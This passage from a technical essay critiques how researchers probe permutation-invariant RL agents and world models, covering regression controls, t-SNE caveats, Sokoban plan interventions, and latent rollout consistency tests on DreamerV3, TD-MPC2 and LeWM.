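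| Cosine of the pole's angle | 0.626 |
| Sine of the pole's angle | 0.233 |
| Pole's angular velocity | 0.550 |

Tang and Ha take this to suggest that some important quantities, such as the two velocities, are well represented in the code. But each entry of the code is a weighted sum of the same five readings, so a regression should recover the readings to some extent whether or not the agent has learned anything. Suppose there are two readings, o₁ and o₂, and two code entries with arbitrary fixed weights, m₁ = o₁ + 3o₂ and m₂ = 2o₁ + o₂. Then o₁ = (3m₂ − m₁)/5 and o₂ = (2m₁ − m₂)/5, so a regression recovers both readings exactly. The same is true for almost any other weights. An untrained ordinary layer with 16 units and five inputs in a fixed order would, before its activation function, give an R² of 1 for all five quantities, so by this measure it would represent the cart and pole better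 than Tang and Ha's trained layer does.

AttentionNeuron's weights are not fixed, because each one depends on the readings its channel has received. If the layer gave every channel the same weight, the code would contain only the total of the readings. For uncorrelated readings, the five R² values would then add up to 1, since each reading would account for its own share of the total's variance. Tang and Ha's values add up to 2.38, so the layer probably does weight the channels differently. It may not have learned to do so, since an untrained LSTM also responds differently to a velocity that swings widely and a cosine that stays between −1 and 1.

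The obvious control is an untrained layer. An experimenter could replay the trained agent's recorded observations and actions through several layers with random weights and repeat the regression. Letting untrained agents choose their own actions would be less informative, because they would visit different states from the trained agent.

Pairing the codes with readings from a different episode would show how much of the regression's fit is due to chance. With 16 pure-noise predictors and n independent moments, a regression has an average R² of 16/(n − 1) on the data used to fit it. For 1,000 moments, this is 0.016. But successive moments in an episode are very similar. If 1,000 steps contained only as much information as 50 independent moments, the average would be 0.33, close to the result for the cart's position. Tang and Ha don't state how many steps they used or whether they tested the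 regression on new episodes.

The regression is also not compared with what the policy uses. The action depends on the code only through one weighted sum of its 16 entries, with weights c_j, and nothing else in the agent receives the code. A change to the code that does not change this sum therefore has no effect on the agent's behaviour, now or later. The regression for the cart's position has different weights, w_j, and moving the code along them changes the action in proportion to Σ_j c_j w_j. If Σ_j c_j w_j is zero, the agent does not use the information captured by the regression, at least in that direction.

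R² is also a poor guide to importance. The sine, which shows which way the pole leans, has the lowest R² of the five. It barely varies once the pole is balanced, and a quantity with little variance gets a low R² even when the predictions are fairly precise. With a typical error of 0.1, R² is 0.99 for a quantity whose standard deviation is 1 and 0.75 for one whose standard deviation is 0.2.

### Attention maps and clusters

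In CarRacing, Tang and Ha marked the patch with the largest attention weight for each of the 1024 queries. This picked out 10 to 20 different patches at each time step, mostly along the edges of the road, and shuffling the screen did not change which places were marked.

Even in an untrained layer, the architecture guarantees that the marks stay on the same patches when the input is shuffled. A patch's key depends only on its contents and the previous action, so shuffling moves the key and attention weight along with the patch.

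The architecture doesn't dictate which places get marked, but an untrained layer might also pick out road edges, so the focus on them may not be evidence of learning. The keys come from differences between frames, which are near zero for plain grass and plain road but large where an edge moves across a patch. The largest product with a query tends to come from an unusual key, even if the query is random. Running an untrained layer on the same frames would show whether it marks road edges too. A marked patch may also have no influence on the steering, because only ten of the 1024 cells reach the controller.

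Tang and Ha plotted the latent codes from one test game of Pong using t-SNE, a method that maps high-dimensional points to two dimensions while trying to keep near neighbours together. They highlighted several groups in the plot. One group came from moments when the agent's paddle had moved to the bottom of the screen and stayed there, and another from moments when the ball was out of sight. They conclude that the layer clearly learned to cluster inputs with similar features.

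Almost any network, trained or not, would produce similar codes for similar screens, and successive frames of a game are similar. t-SNE can also show clusters that are not in the data. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) includes an example in which the plot shows two distinct groups although the original points are all nearly the same distance apart, and another in which a single badly placed point hides two real groups. Earlier theory shows that t-SNE preserves clusters that are round and well separated, so a plot is still a reasonable source of hypotheses. To confirm one, an experimenter could compare distances between the full codes with distances between the raw screens, using pairs of screens that look alike but require opposite moves. If the trained layer separated these pairs more than the pixels do, and more than an untrained layer does, training would have added something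 relevant to play.

### Controls from research on language models

Researchers who probe language models have worked on these problems for longer. In Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), the main worry is that the probe itself learns the task. Their remedy is a control task with arbitrary answers. For instance, if the real task is to name each word's part of speech, the control task gives every distinct word a part of speech at random. Only a probe that memorises words can do well on it. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

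selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang found that probes identified parts of speech about as accurately from a random representation as from one layer of ELMo, an early language model, but selectivity was much higher for the ELMo layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still presents selectivity as the way to check a probe.

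Comparing probes with control probes can overturn a result. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested whether probes could recover an object's colour from six language models. Every probe ranked the right answer in its top ten at least 82% of the time. The control probes did as well or better (for one model, 88.2% against the real probe's 82.4%), so the high scores were not evidence that the models encoded colour.

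Probing studies still need an untrained network as a control when they measure selectivity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that probes were substantially less accurate on the control task when the model had random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe, and low selectivity may reflect a representation that makes individual words easy to tell apart. Untrained networks can also carry a lot of information. In a simulation of randomly connected neurons, *Randomly connected networks generate emergent selectivity and predict decoding properties* (2019) found that a linear classifier could tell a high-frequency stimulus from a low-frequency one with 83% accuracy.

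### Reading roles from each channel's memory

Finding the five readings in the code is little evidence that the agent has identified each channel's role, because the inputs never include the role. The place to look for the role is each channel's memory, before the layer adds up the channels, because the sum doesn't preserve which channel contributed what.

In the cart-pole agent, each copy of the LSTM carries 16 numbers from one step to the next. A linear probe could map these numbers to one of the five roles. It would have only 85 parameters, too few to do much of the identification itself. The experimenter would use the same probe for every copy, reshuffle the inputs at random moments, and plot the probe's accuracy against the number of steps since the last reshuffle.

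Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Even if the memories encoded roles perfectly, the probe would score only 20% immediately after a reshuffle, because on average one channel in five keeps its role and the memories of the others would still indicate their old roles. Scored against the old roles, the probe would be right every time. Accuracy on the new roles should then rise as accuracy on the old roles falls, and the speed of the change would measure how long identification takes.

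That number would help explain why a single reshuffle lowers the agent's score so much. If the probe's accuracy recovered within ten steps, most of the loss would have to come from the time the agent needs to swing the pole up again.

The probe would need several controls. One is to run it on the current reading alone, which shows how well the range of values predicts a channel's role. Another is to run it on an untrained LSTM that receives the same readings and actions. Hewitt and Liang's control task is less useful here. If the experimenter gives each channel a random label in each episode, no probe can predict the labels in new episodes, so any above-chance result on the real roles looks selective.

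This is a proposed experiment. Neither Tang and Ha nor Pedersen and Risi report decoding roles from their agents' memories. The closest published evidence is a set of plots that Pedersen and Risi interpret as showing units switching roles.

### Why a reshuffle is already an internal intervention

Let H be the list of the agent's memories, one for each copy of the LSTM, and let O be the list of readings. Let A(H, O) be the action the agent chooses. If a reordering P applies to both lists, every reading keeps its memory and the layer adds up the same terms, so

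A(PH, PO) = A(H, O)

In a mid-episode reshuffle, the readings change places and the memories stay where they are. The agent then computes A(H, PO). Reordering both lists by P⁻¹, which undoes P, makes no difference to the action, and therefore

A(H, PO) = A(P⁻¹H, P⁻¹PO) = A(P⁻¹H, O)

The right-hand side describes an agent with its inputs in their original order and its memories rearranged. Each memory then updates from the same reading in both cases, so the two agents also match at every later step.

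For example, suppose one memory was built up from the cart's position and gives a gain of 1, while another was built up from the pole's angular velocity and gives a gain of 3. For simplicity, suppose also that the gains depend only on the memories. With readings of 0.4 and 2.0, the two channels contribute 1·0.4 + 3·2.0 = 6.4. Swapping the readings changes the contribution to 1·2.0 + 3·0.4 = 3.2. Swapping the memories instead gives 3·0.4 + 1·2.0, which is also 3.2.

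When Tang and Ha reshuffled the cart-pole inputs, they in effect permuted the agent's memories. The fall in its score is therefore causal evidence that the agent uses those memories. A probe alone could not provide such evidence. The intervention is also unusually clean, because it only rearranges memories that the agent produced itself.

The equivalence suggests finer experiments, which Tang and Ha did not run. An experimenter could swap the memories in each of the ten pairs, such as those for the sine and the cosine, one pair at a time, to find out which swaps hurt performance. Resetting the memories to their starting values would show whether wrong memories hurt performance more than having none.

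The agent may struggle with reshuffles because each channel's memory encodes that channel's role, or because it only tracks recent changes in the channel's reading. Transplanting memories between episodes could separate these explanations. Suppose the cart's position channel currently reads 0.4. Its memory could be replaced with one from the position channel of another episode, taken when that channel read −1.5, or with one from an angular velocity channel that had just read 0.4. If memories mainly encode roles, the position memory should do little harm despite the jump in the reading, and the angular velocity memory should do more. If they mainly track recent changes, the reverse should happen.

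The same algebra applies to Pedersen and Risi's full model, as long as its integrator keeps its own memory. Reshuffling the inputs every five steps barely changed that model's balancing score, so permuting its four input memories that often also does almost no harm. Either the memories adjust within a step or two, or the agent hardly depends on them. The second explanation is plausible because the memoryless version also succeeds at this task. A probe might therefore decode roles accurately from those memories without revealing anything about how the agent balances the pole.

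### Probes of the IRIS and DIAMOND world models

In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) applied probes with several of the missing controls to two explicit world models, IRIS and DIAMOND. Both predict the next frames of a video game. IRIS compresses each frame into 16 discrete tokens, and a transformer then predicts the tokens that follow. DIAMOND generates the next frame by gradually removing noise from an image. Neither model receives shuffled inputs, so the results are relevant to what a network encodes about its environment but not to identification.

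Zhang took 10,000 frames each from the games Breakout and Pong, and read the true positions of the ball and paddle from each game's memory. The table gives the R² of linear probes on Breakout frames left out of training, using the best layer of each world model.

| Probe's input | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
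| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.9989 | 0.9998 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.9994 | 1.0000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |

The near-perfect results for the paddle and the score are not evidence of learning, because a linear probe can already decode both from the pixels. The ball is a better test because a linear probe on the pixels fails to decode it, while probes on the world models decode it fairly well.

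The controls also have problems. An R² below zero means that the probe predicts worse than a constant guess, and probes trained on shuffled labels should score only slightly below zero if they have enough data. In an ordinary regression with n training frames and p useless features, the average R² on new frames is about −p/(n − p), so a score of −0.5 would require a third as many features as frames. Zhang's probes include a mild penalty on large weights, but they still appear to have fitted a lot of noise. The pixel probe may have failed on the ball for the same reason, since a probe with thousands of inputs can fail even when those inputs contain the answer, as these pixels do.

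Subtracting negative control scores would exaggerate the result. For IRIS and the ball's horizontal position, the real score minus the shuffled-label score is 0.85 − (−0.51) = 1.36, which is higher than a perfect probe's score. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports the same effect in a language model, where selectivity exceeded the real probe's score because the control's R² was negative. Treating a negative control as zero and reporting 0.85 is safer. Zhang uses "selectivity gap" differently, to mean the advantage of a small neural network over a linear probe.

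For IRIS, neural network probes had only a small advantage over linear probes. In one of DIAMOND's later layers, however, a linear probe for the ball's horizontal position scored −0.27, while a neural network probe scored 0.91. A linear probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that a layer lacks the information.

In IRIS, the part that compresses single frames already gives an R² of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer raises this only to 0.85. Zhang suggests that the first part encodes where things are and the transformer handles how they move. As Zhang acknowledges, the probes don't test whether the transformer handles movement, because they predict only positions in the current frame. A probe for the ball's velocity, or for its position several frames later, would come closer to testing this.

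Zhang then intervened on IRIS by pushing its internal values h in the direction ŵ that the probe had found:

h′ = h + αŵ

The model's predictions changed more as the push α grew, with a correlation of 0.97 for the ball's horizontal position, its vertical position and the paddle. Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations.

The correlation doesn't support this conclusion, because almost any direction would produce it. The measure of change was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two predictions are the same. For small pushes in a smooth network it is approximately

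½ α² ŵᵀFŵ

where F is a matrix that describes how sensitive the predictions are around h. Changing the direction changes the size of the effect but not its growth with α². If the pushes are evenly spread from zero upwards, the correlation between α and α² is √(15/16), or 0.97. The reported changes are indeed small, at 0.002 for the ball and 0.033 for the paddle with a push of 40. By the same measure, replacing the token that covers the score and part of the bricks changed the predictions by more than 1.

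Random directions of the same length would provide the missing comparison. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) makes this comparison for a robot policy by counting how often the probe's direction has a larger effect than all three random ones. It would also help to check that pushing the ball's code to the right makes IRIS predict a ball further right. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) does a similar check on models that generate videos of a rolling ball. Among videos in which the ball rolled left, pushing along the probe's "right" direction reversed the ball in many, while pushing along its "left" direction reversed it in none.

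Large pushes may also disrupt the network by taking it into states it never normally reaches. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) checks for this by comparing the altered values with the originals. The weakest push was 15% as long as the original vector and barely changed the vector's direction. The strongest was half as long as the original, so any change in behaviour is harder to interpret.

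### Finding plans in a Sokoban agent

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of this kind on a reinforcement learning agent, combining probes, observation over time and interventions. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent is model-free, meaning its designers gave it no explicit world model. Before each move, it goes through three "ticks", running all three of its recurrent layers in each one. Each layer keeps 32 internal values for every square of the 8 by 8 board.

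Bush and colleagues asked what an agent would need to encode if it planned ahead, and chose two properties of each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each property can also take the value "never". Neither is in the observation, because both depend on the agent's future actions.

The researchers trained linear probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes with new levels. The simplest probe received only the 32 values at one square and had 160 parameters. They scored the probes by macro F1, which averages over the five possible answers so that the very common "never" doesn't dominate. *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, a summary by the study's first author, reports scores above 0.8 for the agent's movements and 0.86 for the boxes in every layer. Probes on the observation scored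 0.2 and 0.25, respectively.

The observation probes are a fairly weak control. The simplest one receives only what is on a single square, so any network that passes information between squares has an advantage. An untrained network would be a fairer comparison, and the study partly provides one by repeating the probes every million steps over the first 50 million steps of training. As the probes' scores rose, the agent also gained more from extra time to think. This correlation shows that the plans took time to develop, but not that one improvement caused the other, because many things improve together during training.

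To study how plans form, Bush and colleagues next made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and decoded its plan after each tick. The plans predicted the agent's later behaviour steadily better as the ticks passed. A fixed lookup of memorised responses would not be expected to improve while the board stayed the same. In individual episodes, the decoded routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and the agent sometimes dropped a short route that turned out to be blocked. The agent also formed coherent plans in levels with six boxes, which it had never encountered in training.

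Finally, they tested whether the plans affect what the agent does. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's "never" direction to the internal values at squares on the short route, and its direction for the appropriate movement at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They used 200 levels to test the agent's own path and 200 to test the path of a box. As a control, they repeated everything with random directions of similar length.

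| Altered plan | Layer | Success with the probes' directions | Success with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% ± 32.7 |
| Agent's path | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% ± 36.8 |
| Agent's path | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% ± 37.9 |
| Box's path | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% ± 13.9 |
| Box's path | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% ± 25.8 |
| Box's path | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% ± 5.4 |

Random directions worked surprisingly often, in about 30% of trials in most rows, probably because any strong disturbance on the short route can stop the agent from taking it, and the long route is then the obvious alternative. Their standard deviations are very large, which suggests that a few random directions worked very well and others hardly at all. The first row for the box's path is the least convincing. The last row is the most convincing, because random directions almost never moved the box onto the long route, while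 the probes' directions did so four times out of five.

The probes and interventions make up for each other's weaknesses. The probes could have found information that the agent doesn't use, but the interventions show that it does use it. The interventions could have worked by simply disrupting the agent, but after them the decoded plan changed to a coherent route along the long path. An alternative explanation for all of these results would have to be rather contrived.

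### The circuit behind the plans

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a separately trained Sokoban agent of the same design, mostly without probes. They inspected all 96 of its internal maps, each of which has one value per square. In 59 of them, a high value on a square means that the agent or a box will leave that square in a particular direction. They call these 59 maps "path channels", although they are internal values, not input channels.

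To test the labels, the researchers repeatedly erased what the maps had stored from earlier ticks and let the network recompute them from the current observation. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6% when they did this to the 59 path maps and by 10.5% when they did it to the other 37. To control for the difference in number, they also did it to 37 path maps chosen at random, and the share fell by 41.3%.

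They also altered the maps to make the agent take a different action, and compared the results with interventions based on earlier probes.

| What the experimenters altered | Success |
|---|---|
| Box maps | 86.3% |
| Box plan, using a probe's direction | 82.5% |
| Agent maps | 53.2% |
| Agent plan, using a probe's direction | 20.7% |

The probes did worse because they also gave weight to maps that merely correlate with the plan. A probe is trained only to predict, so it relies on any value that helps, whether or not the network goes on to use that value. The figures for the agent's plan are low partly because the maps for that plan matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. Success in this test requires a particular next action in ordinary play, so the 20.7% is not comparable with the 98.8% that Bush and colleagues achieved in specially built levels.

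The finding most relevant to knowledge of dynamics concerns the weights that connect the maps. If the map for "push right" is active on one square, these weights activate it on the next square to the right, which is where the box would end up. Matching weights handle the other directions, turns, and working backwards from a target. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and delete it. These weights make up part of an internal rule for the dynamics. The rule covers how positions change and which moves are impossible, but it does not produce a complete picture of the next board.

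Because they understood the mechanism, Taufeeque and colleagues could also predict the effect of changing it. The agent had trained on 10 by 10 boards and its plans faded over longer distances, but multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4 let it solve a 40 by 40 level. They found the same kinds of maps and weights in four other agents trained from different random starting points.

The Sokoban agents always receive the board in the same layout, and their internal maps copy that layout. An agent with shuffled inputs has no map laid out this way, so an experimenter would first have to find out what each of its memories stores.

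Researchers can also combine probes with changes to the task that should make no difference. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate grids presented as text. Rotating, reflecting or transposing a grid made no statistically significant difference to its performance. Probes recovered a coarse map with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. Comparing the moves with both the decoded map and the true grid can distinguish a poor decision from a sensible one based on mistaken positions. An equivalent test for a shuffled cart-pole agent would check whether its pushes just after a reshuffle fit the roles decoded from its memories.

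### The charge of circularity

Richens and colleagues object to using interventions to prove that an agent has a world model. In these tests, the experimenter alters the supposed model inside the agent and requires the agent's behaviour to change to match. They argue that this amounts to assuming that the agent still performs well after the intervention. Richens and Everitt had already shown that an agent able to adapt to a wide enough range of changes must have a causal model of its environment, so using the test would mean assuming what it is meant to establish. Richens and colleagues add that when a probe is trained on labelled examples, it may be unclear whether the world model is in the agent, the probe or both together.

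The best reply is that the experimenter doesn't have to assume the behaviour will match, because the experiment measures whether it does. If the Sokoban agent had chosen its routes by some other means, changing its decoded plan would have left it on the short route. Some interventions do fail, as those using random directions did for the box's path in the last layer. Once the experimenter has observed the agent adapting, they can apply Richens and Everitt's result to that observation without circular reasoning.

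The objection still limits what the result can establish, because the theorem requires adaptation to a wide range of changes and Bush and colleagues tested only two kinds of detour. Their result supports the claim that certain internal values guide the agent's choice of route, but it doesn't show that the agent has a causal model of the whole game. Bush and colleagues chose their directions for how well they predicted behaviour in ordinary levels, then tested them in levels built for the purpose. This avoided the circular reasoning of trying many directions, keeping the one that steered the agent, and then citing the steering as evidence.

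The model of the environment is probably in the agent rather than the probe, because a probe with 160 parameters has little room for one and Taufeeque and colleagues found the route-extending rule in the agent's own weights. Permuting the cart-pole agent's memories doesn't require a probe or a decision in advance about what the memories mean. But the fall in the score doesn't show what they encode, so the role probe and the transplants are still needed.

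## Testing internal predictions against the environment

A probe on an agent's memories can show what they record about the present. An agent that also knows the dynamics must have an internal rule that turns its encoding of the current state into its encoding of the next state. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) turns this criterion into a measurement for agents with an explicit world model.

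### Faithful latent world models

The world models they study have two parts. An encoder computes a latent code z_t from the observations and actions so far, and a learned rule f̂ predicts the next code from the current code and action. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call such a model faithful if it meets two conditions after some initial number of steps:

- Dynamics equivariance: f̂(z_t, a_t) = z_{t+1}. The predicted code must equal the code that the encoder computes once the next observation has arrived.
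- State sufficiency: if two moments have the same code, the environment must be in the same state at both.

An experimenter can check equivariance without knowing the true state, because both sides of the equation are internal to the model. But an encoder that always outputs 7 passes this check with the rule "the next code is 7". State sufficiency excludes this encoder, because the encoder gives different states the same code.

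The initial steps give the encoder time to gather evidence that a single observation lacks, such as velocities when the input is an image. An agent with shuffled channels could also use these steps to identify the channels, though it would need a new set of steps after every reshuffle.

Real models meet the conditions only approximately, so Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider measure the first one by latent rollout consistency (LRC). They encode the start of an episode and apply f̂ repeatedly, giving it the recorded actions but no further observations. After H steps, they compare the predicted code ẑ_H with the code z_H that the encoder computes from what actually happened:

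LRC(H) = R²(z_H, ẑ_H)

Suppose the code is a single number and there are three test episodes. After ten steps, the encoder gives 1, 2 and 6, while the model predicted 2, 2 and 5. The squared errors add up to 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. The squared distances of the true codes from their average, 3, add up to 4 + 1 + 9 = 14. LRC(10) is therefore 1 − 2/14, or about 86%. A model that predicted 3 every time would score zero. When the code has several entries, the ones that vary more between episodes affect the score more.

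A high LRC can be misleading if the code leaves out most of the state. For example, a code that recorded only the order of the channels would stay the same throughout an episode without reshuffles. Always predicting "no change" would then give an LRC of 100%, even though the code contained nothing about the cart or the pole. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore also trained probes to decode the state from the code. They then decoded the predicted codes into physical quantities and compared these with the simulator. Across their models and tasks, accuracy in physical units had a rank correlation of 0.81 with LRC.

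### Failures of dynamics that state probes miss

To show why decoding the state is not enough, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider built a cart-pole controller with no learned parts. It chose each push by simulating 50 random sequences of pushes and taking the first push of the best sequence. They then damaged the controller in three ways, with 15 levels of noise.

In one version, the controller received the true state, but noise corrupted the simulated transitions. Probes still decoded the current state perfectly at every noise level, while LRC and the reward fell together. The setup guaranteed the probe result, because the noise did not affect the encoding of the current state, and a probe that decodes only the current state cannot detect errors in the rule for predicting future states.

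Another version had the same noise but stored the state in scrambled coordinates. Even without noise, when the controller worked well, a linear probe decoded the state poorly, but a small neural network decoded it perfectly. The last version had exact transitions and a noisy encoder. Its reward could stay high while LRC collapsed, because small errors in the starting code grew as the simulation ran forward. A low LRC alone therefore doesn't show whether the error comes from the encoder or the transition rule.

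### High reward with poor prediction

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested three kinds of learned world model. DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct its observations and predict rewards. TD-MPC2 learns to predict rewards and its own next code but does not reconstruct its observations. LeWM learns only to predict its own next code, and a separate planner uses it to choose actions. The tasks were swinging up a pole on a fixed pivot (Pendulum), swinging up a pole on a moving cart (CartPole), and touching a target with a two-jointed arm (Reacher). Each model learned from either the true state or images, with four training runs for each combination. The researchers measured LRC on 1,000 episodes of random actions.

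The results for CartPole show how much depends on the input. Rewards are out of about 1,000.

| Model | LRC(10) from states | LRC(30) from states | Reward from states | LRC(10) from images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95.2% | 81.9% | 871 | 63.8% |
| TD-MPC2 | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 | 29.6% |
| LeWM | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 | 96.7% |

With images, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 solved the task even though their predictions were poor. LeWM predicted accurately from images over ten steps, but its reward was only 151. Ten steps last a fraction of a second, far less than a swing-up takes.

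Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider conclude that none of the models solves its task by faithfully modelling the dynamics. This is hard to reconcile with the LeWM model that learned CartPole from states, which predicted almost perfectly over 30 steps and earned a reward of 757. The conclusion fits the models that learned from images much better.

Images are difficult partly because a single frame doesn't reveal velocity. When probes decoded positions, their error was 0% to 7% of a shuffled-label control's error in most conditions, compared with 3% to 22% for velocities. Supplying the true velocities along with the images raised TD-MPC2's LRC(10) on CartPole from 29.6% to 80.8%, but it hardly changed LeWM's reward, and DreamerV3's LRC(10) fell to 37.9%.

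The low scores could have come from testing on random actions, which lead to states that a trained controller rarely visits. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider repeated the measurements on each model's own play, and LRC stayed the same or fell in every case except LeWM learning Reacher from images.

They also analysed a large TD-MPC2 model that its developers trained on 30 control tasks at once. Across the tasks, the rank correlation between reward and LRC(30) was −0.11. On most of the tasks with a simulated walker, the model's reward was nearly maximal and its LRC was close to zero. With only 30 tasks, the data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.3. The analysis also compares tasks rather than better and worse models of the same task, so it doesn't show that improving a model's predictions would leave its reward unchanged.

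### Planning with the learned dynamics alone

TD-MPC2 can succeed with poor long-range predictions because its usual controller plans only three steps ahead and uses a learned value estimate for everything after that. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed the parts that predict reward, predict value and choose actions, then planned with the frozen dynamics alone. A small probe decoded each predicted code into a physical state, and the planner chose the actions that brought these states closest to the goal.

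Without the value estimate, the planner had to look 20 to 50 steps ahead to swing up a pole. Models trained on states recovered their usual reward of about 900, but models trained on images reached only about 550 on Pendulum and 400 on CartPole. In Reacher, looking one step ahead was enough, and both kinds of model solved the task. On the swing-up tasks, then, the other trained parts had been compensating for inaccurate dynamics. The probe may also account for some of the lower reward, because it had to decode predicted codes unlike those it was trained on.

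A planner can earn low reward even when its learned dynamics are good. Vesessook and Yang's *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* examined planners that score only the last step of a plan but carry out just the beginning before planning again. They found that evaluating models like LeWM with this scoring rule can be misleading, and that other rules substantially improve results on several tasks. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider avoided this problem by scoring every step of each plan.

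A follow-up shows that the opposite mismatch between accurate prediction and successful control can also occur. In *world2vec*, Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict its codes up to 40 steps ahead instead of one. The model's rule predicts how fast the code is changing rather than the next code. Because LRC can be high for an uninformative code, they added a retrieval test, in which the predicted code must be closer to the code of the actual future observation than to the codes of 512 other observations. All the models in the table learned from images, and the two prediction scores are averages over the three tasks.

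| Model | LRC after 1 second | Correct retrievals | Pendulum reward | Reacher reward | CartPole reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 52.3% | 52.7% | 668 | 792 | 899 |
| TD-MPC2 | 15.5% | 12.1% | 911 | 744 | 894 |
| LeWM | 0.0% | 1.7% | 5 | 69 | 171 |
| world2vec, better version | 97.7% | 70.7% | 826 | 895 | 232 |

On CartPole, world2vec had an LRC of 97.7% but retrieved the right future only 39.0% of the time and failed the task. Its predictions were evidently close relative to the scale of the whole code, but not precise enough to distinguish similar futures.

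Training data can matter as much as the method. On Reacher, a LeWM model trained on the data released by its developers had an LRC of 0.0% but reached 81.6% of nearby goals. A second model, trained on the new data of Schmidt and colleagues, had an LRC of 95.2% but reached 14.7%. The LRC test used episodes from the new data, which favoured the second model, so neither LRC score measures a model's knowledge independently of the test data.

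All these models were explicitly trained to predict, and some still performed their tasks without predicting well. Tang and Ha's agents had no such training, so their scores are even weaker evidence that they can predict.

### The mixing experiment

Unlike states, images leave out velocity and present positions in a complicated form. To study the effect of form alone, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider passed the full five-number CartPole state through a fixed scrambling function before it reached the encoder. One layer of scrambling multiplies the state by a 5 × 5 matrix, so each new number is a weighted sum of all five. In versions with two or three layers, each layer after the first multiplies any negative numbers by 0.2 before applying another matrix.

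Every step is reversible. One example uses only the cart's position, 0.4, and velocity, −1.2. Replacing them with their sum and difference gives −0.8 and 1.6, and dividing the negative number by 5 gives −0.16 and 1.6. Multiplying −0.16 by 5 recovers −0.8. Half of −0.8 + 1.6 is the position, 0.4, and half of −0.8 − 1.6 is the velocity, −1.2. The scrambled numbers therefore contain all the information in the state.

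The researchers trained a new model from scratch at each depth. LeWM solved the task with zero or one layer but failed with two or three, and its LRC fell along with its reward. Relative to the shuffled-label control, the position decoding error was about 0.5% with one layer and more than 1.5% with two. Since nothing was missing from the input, the failure must have come from the difficulty of learning in those coordinates.

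This difficulty depends on the training method. In Schmidt and colleagues' version of the experiment, world2vec still solved CartPole through five layers, though its reward fell from about 850 to 700. Similar models trained to predict a single step collapsed at two or more layers. But the two experiments scrambled different things. The later one left out the velocities, turned the remaining quantities into 50 numbers, and gave the encoder three successive observations.

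A shuffle is a much simpler reversible change than any of these. Multiplying by a matrix with rows (0, 0, 1), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) turns (2, 5, 8) into (8, 2, 5). This is a single layer in which each output copies one input, and it leaves the distances between observations unchanged. LeWM's success with one layer of general mixing suggests that it could also learn from channels in a fixed, unfamiliar order. A stronger reason to expect this is that the state version of LeWM starts with a fully connected network, which learns equally well from any fixed order.

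Neither group tested shuffles or changed the scrambling after training. LeWM's failure with two layers is therefore not evidence that shuffled channels are hard to model, because a shuffle does not bend the coordinates. Nor does its success with one layer suggest that it would cope with a new order in each episode, because training can build the reversal of a fixed scrambling into the weights. The results still support a general caution that the form of an input can keep an agent from learning the dynamics, even when the input contains everything the agent needs.

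### Knowing the state without knowing the order

When the order varies, an agent could predict the environment's next state or the next observation in its shuffled order. Suppose the shuffled observation is (0.87, 2.0, 0.4, 0.5, −1.2), in which the third number is the cart's position. As in the earlier example, the cart will next be at 0.28 if there is no push. An agent could encode the cart's position and predict 0.28 without encoding which channel carries it. To predict that the third number will be 0.28, it would need to know the order as well as the state.

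| What the agent holds | A prediction that would test it | What else could explain success |
|---|---|---|
| The state only | The cart will be at 0.28 | A code that changes little from step to step |
| The state and the current order | The third number will be 0.28 | Extending each channel's own recent trend |
| Neither | No forecast beyond simple trends | – |

The latent code of Tang and Ha's cart-pole agent is identical under all 120 fixed input orders, so if the experimenter picks the order at random, the code carries no information about it. The separate memories for each channel could still hold the order. The code fails state sufficiency by design, and so cannot be faithful, if the state is defined to include the hidden order, but it could pass if the state covers only the cart and pole.

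Predicting the third input's next value is a weak test of whether the agent knows the order of its inputs, because the agent can just continue the trend. If the last two values were 0.52 and 0.40, this gives 0.28. A better test would compare the agent's predictions for two different pushes after the same history. A push changes the cart's velocity almost at once and its position later, so the agent has to predict which input will change first.

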